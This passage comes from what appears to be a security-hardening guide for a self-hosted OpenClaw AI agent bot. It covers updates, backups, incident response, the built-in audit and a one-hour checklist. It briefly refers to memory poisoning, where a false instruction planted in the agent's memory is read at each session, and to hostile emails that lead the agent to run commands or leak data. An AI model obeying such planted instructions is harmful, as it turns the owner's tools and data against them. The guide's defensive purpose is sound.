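which may be more than the server costs. Four checks a day cost a sixth as much. For a personal bot, the morning summary already does much the same for free, as long as the owner notices when it doesn't arrive.

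An alert for repeated log entries about too many failed logins is also useful. In the example, nobody outside can reach the login, so such an entry would mean that a port has opened or that a script on a web page is trying to log in through the tunnel.

### Updates and backups

OpenClaw reports that it published 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, or one every 2.2 days, which is more often than most people want to read release notes. An owner who updates weekly runs each flaw for an average of three or four days after its fix is released. That seems acceptable for a bot without open ports, but a bot with a public webhook needs quicker updates. Using the release line that receives mainly security fixes reduces the risk that an update breaks something.

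Updates can also cause outages. Version 2.0 moved conversations into a database, and Pogorelec warns that conversations created after the move don't appear if the owner goes back to an older version. Recovering conversations from before the move takes extra steps. The owner should make a backup before a large update and check that the backup works. Version 2026.10.1 added full backups, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, and most server companies can also copy the whole disk.

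A backup contains the bot's tokens and private conversations, so it should be encrypted and stored where the agent can't access it. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent can read or delete it. Keeping several older copies also helps, because the latest backup may already contain a false memory like the one Walsh planted. Before restoring to a new server, the owner has to stop the old gateway, because Telegram doesn't let two copies of a bot poll at the same time.

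### After a break-in

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* begins with containment, which means stopping the gateway, putting it back on loopback and disabling risky direct messages. The owner may want to copy the log first, because by default the gateway writes it to the temporary folder, which many Linux systems empty when they restart. In the ClawDocs container that folder exists only in memory, so the log is lost when the container stops. Owners can avoid this by saving the log elsewhere from the start.

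The owner then replaces the secrets, which for the example bot are the gateway's token, the Telegram bot token, the WhatsApp link, the model key and the passwords for the mailbox and calendar. Transcripts keep whatever people typed, so the owner should also change any password that the owner or sister pasted into a chat. Afterward the owner should confirm that the old credentials no longer work.

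If the attacker could run commands on the server, they may also be able to steal any new keys put on it. It's safer to cancel the old keys from another computer, set up a fresh server and create the new keys there. The owner should also read the agent's memory files before copying them over, because they may contain a false instruction that the agent reads at the start of each session, and replacing passwords won't remove it.

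### What the built-in audit can find

OpenClaw's "openclaw security audit" command checks the configuration for risky settings. It looks for chats open to strangers, a gateway that listens too widely, short tokens, files that other users can read, and plugins that load without an allowlist. It also catches settings that don't do what the owner probably expects, such as a detailed sandbox configuration while the sandbox is off. A deeper version also tries to connect to the running gateway.

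The command can repair only a few problems itself. It restricts open groups to an allowlist, turns back on the setting that hides secrets in logs, and tightens file permissions. It doesn't close the gateway's port or remove tools, because the owner may have wanted them.

A clean result shows only that the settings are sensible. The 24 flaws that Trail of Bits confirmed were in the program's code, and some arose because permissions didn't carry over from one step of a request to the next, according to ClawBeat. A check of the owner's settings can't find such flaws or predict which instructions in emails the model will follow.

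OpenClaw recommends rerunning the deeper audit after any change that opens the gateway further, and testing that an approved person can get in and a stranger can't. The owner of the example bot can test this by messaging the bot from a friend's phone.

### If there is only an hour

OpenClaw's order for fixing audit findings starts with chats where strangers can use an agent that has tools. It then moves to public exposure of the gateway, remote browser control, file permissions, plugins and the choice of model. A slightly different order makes sense for the example server because this list covers only settings and leaves out updates, spending and recovery.

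| Minutes | Step | Main attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Save a copy of the server and install the current version | Known flaws |
| 10 | Put the gateway on loopback and scan the server from outside | Takeover through the control page |
| 10 | List the two users' IDs and leave the group | Strangers giving orders |
| 5 | Set a spending limit at the model provider | A large bill |
| 15 | Apply the hardened baseline and turn off Telegram link previews | Hostile emails that run commands or leak data |
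| 5 | Run the audit and let it make its repairs | Overlooked settings |
| 5 | Set a memory limit and automatic restarts | Long outages after a crash |

The list omits the sandbox because the baseline already removes the command line and file tools, leaving little to contain. Setting up the sandbox becomes the next task when the owner wants those tools back. The family group can also return once the owner has time to decide who in it may use the bot.
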